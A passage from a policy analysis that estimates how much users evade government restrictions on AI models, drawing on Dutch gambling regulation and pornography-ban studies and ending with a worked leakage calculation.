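| Approved users get the newest model, others keep the previous one | 20% | $12 | 5% |
| The newest model arrives three months late, after tests | 20% | $40 | Almost nobody |
| The provider blocks a few dangerous functions | 5% | $12 | Almost nobody |

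Leaving a good legal version on sale cuts evasion from 55% to 5% without any extra enforcement. A short delay does even better, because few people will spend an evening setting up a workaround they need for only three months. But those who do can reuse it during the next delay, when evasion costs them only $8 a month. If all users had the workaround, 14% would evade at that price. A government that delays every model may therefore see more evasion with each delay.

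Blocking particular functions hardly affects people who use a chatbot for emails. A criminal who wants a blocked function loses all the value he wanted from the model, and so does an honest security researcher. The rule's effect on them depends on how good the filter is and whether another model will perform the function. A filter that blocks too much also brings ordinary users back into the gray market. If it took away 30% of the value instead of 5%, about 14% would evade.

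Limiting access to approved customers works best when the list is short, as with Mythos 5. If millions of users were approved, some would sell their accounts, as people already do with identity-checked Claude accounts.

When countries restrict a product together, people have fewer places to get it, though this doesn't reduce demand. Which countries join matters more than how many. If twenty countries without an AI developer banned a model together, their people could still get it from another country, whereas an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the companies that make the best models. The $40 in the table is based on the assumption of such an agreement.

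The Netherlands shows how limits on the legal version of a product can make it less appealing. It legalised online gambling in 2021, and licensed companies compete with illegal sites. In October 2024 the gambling regulator, the KSA, limited how much people could deposit at licensed sites unless they shared data about their income. Licensed companies' share of gambling revenue then fell from 56% in early 2025 to 53% later that year, according to SBC News' *KSA chair warns of black market activity* (2026). The KSA's chair, Michel Groothuizen, said the regulator's own protective measures might be part of the reason.

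Three percentage points is a small change in a rough estimate, and Groothuizen also said that illegal gambling was growing in other countries. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026), a letter to parliament, describes the legal share as comparable to before. The response was clearer inside the legal market. The limit applied to each account, and by late 2025 about 500,000 players were using 1.38 million accounts a month, up from 1.29 million earlier that year (SoloAzar's *Monitoring report spring 2026* (2026)). The KSA thinks the limit probably caused the increase. An AI rule that capped each account's use would give users the same reason to open more accounts.

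### How to measure whether a rule holds

A government should start measuring use months before the rule begins so it can check, as Brown and colleagues did, that use is following the same trend as in the places it will be compared with. The baseline should cover hours or requests as well as users, and officials should decide in advance what they will publish. In July 2026 Ofcom refused a request for its documents on circumvention and displacement because finding them would take more than 18 hours of staff time.

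Officials can estimate how much use to expect without the rule by looking at similar countries that don't have it. But evaders may distort the comparison by using VPNs to appear to be in one of those countries. If three million evaders all appeared to be in a country with 20 million real users, its measured use would be 15% too high, and officials would underestimate leakage.

No single indicator is enough to tell whether a restriction holds, because VPN counts, providers' records and surveys each miss something, and official estimates change. In October 2025 the KSA put the legal share of Dutch gambling revenue at about 49%. CPG reported this as the first time the illegal online market had overtaken the legal one. The KSA later corrected its earlier figures, and its next estimate was 53%. If several indicators with different faults roughly agree, a mistake in one matters less.

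The first month is too early to judge whether a restriction holds. In Brown and colleagues' study, time on all adult sites fell by about 3% in the first four weeks after Pornhub closed and by 8% in the next five, so a measurement at four weeks would have missed more than half of the fall. The Australian teenagers, by contrast, obeyed less as the months passed. Measuring at one month, six months and a year would catch either pattern.

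Heavy users need to be counted separately. About 91% of Dutch gamblers use only legal sites, according to SoloAzar, yet 47% of the money goes to illegal ones. If both estimates are right, the other 9% each lose, on average, at least nine times as much as those who use only legal sites. American pornography use is also concentrated among heavy users. In Brown and colleagues' data, the heaviest third of devices that visited any adult site accounted for about 95% of the time spent on those sites.

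### A worked example

Suppose a government bans hosted frontier models, which 20 million people in the country use, but leaves older models on sale. A year later, officials want to know how much people there still use the banned models.

In similar countries the number of users has grown by 25% on average, with a range of 10% to 40%. Without the ban, the country would therefore have had about 25 million users, within a range of 22 to 28 million. The number of VPN users jumped to eight million in the first month and has settled at five million. In an anonymous survey, 60% of them, or three million people, say they use the VPN for banned chatbots, though the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. A sample of relay traffic suggests that another million people use relays without a VPN, though the number could be between half a million and two and a half million.

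That makes four million evaders, or 16% of the 25 million expected users. In the earlier examples, evaders valued the product at 1.6 to 2.5 times the average, so suppose they use it twice as much as an average user would have. Leakage, which is a share of use, is then 4 × 2 ÷ 25, or 32%. Each row of the table changes one number and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Unknown | Low | Middle | High | Leakage from low to high |
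|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users expected without the ban | 22 million | 25 million | 28 million | 36% to 29% |
| Evaders with a VPN | 2 million | 3 million | 4 million | 24% to 40% |
| Other relay users | 0.5 million | 1 million | 2.5 million | 28% to 44% |
| Evaders' use, compared with the average | 1 times | 2 times | 3 times | 16% to 48% |

Leakage would be 9% if every unknown erred in the direction that lowers it, and 89% if every one erred in the other direction. Either extreme is unlikely if the errors are unrelated. Taking the square root of the sum of the squared proportional errors gives a more reasonable range of about 17% to 62%.

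To narrow the leakage estimate, officials most need to know how much evaders use the product. If they knew it was exactly twice the average, the range would shrink to 22% to 46%. Knowing any one of the other three numbers exactly would leave the top of the range at about 59% or more. Most public figures count people, not how much each person uses the product, so this number is often missing. The government could get it by paying a panel of volunteers to let software log their use, as Comscore does. A panel of 10,000 people who would have used the banned models would include about 1,600 evaders, which is plenty to estimate their use.

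At the earlier rate of one user in 100,000, the country had 200 people who wanted to cause a catastrophe when the ban began, and a panel of 10,000 would probably include none of them. The government could instead hire 50 people with suitable skills and count how many could get the banned model within a week, without having them ask it anything harmful. If 45 succeeded, the best estimate would be that the ban stops 10% of equally capable people, with a margin of error from about 3% to 22%.

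Hired testers don't fear prison, so the ban may deter more real criminals than the test suggests, but a real attacker may have months to try. For a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, the testers' success rate matters far more than leakage. The testers should also try the best open-weight model, since an attacker could use that instead.
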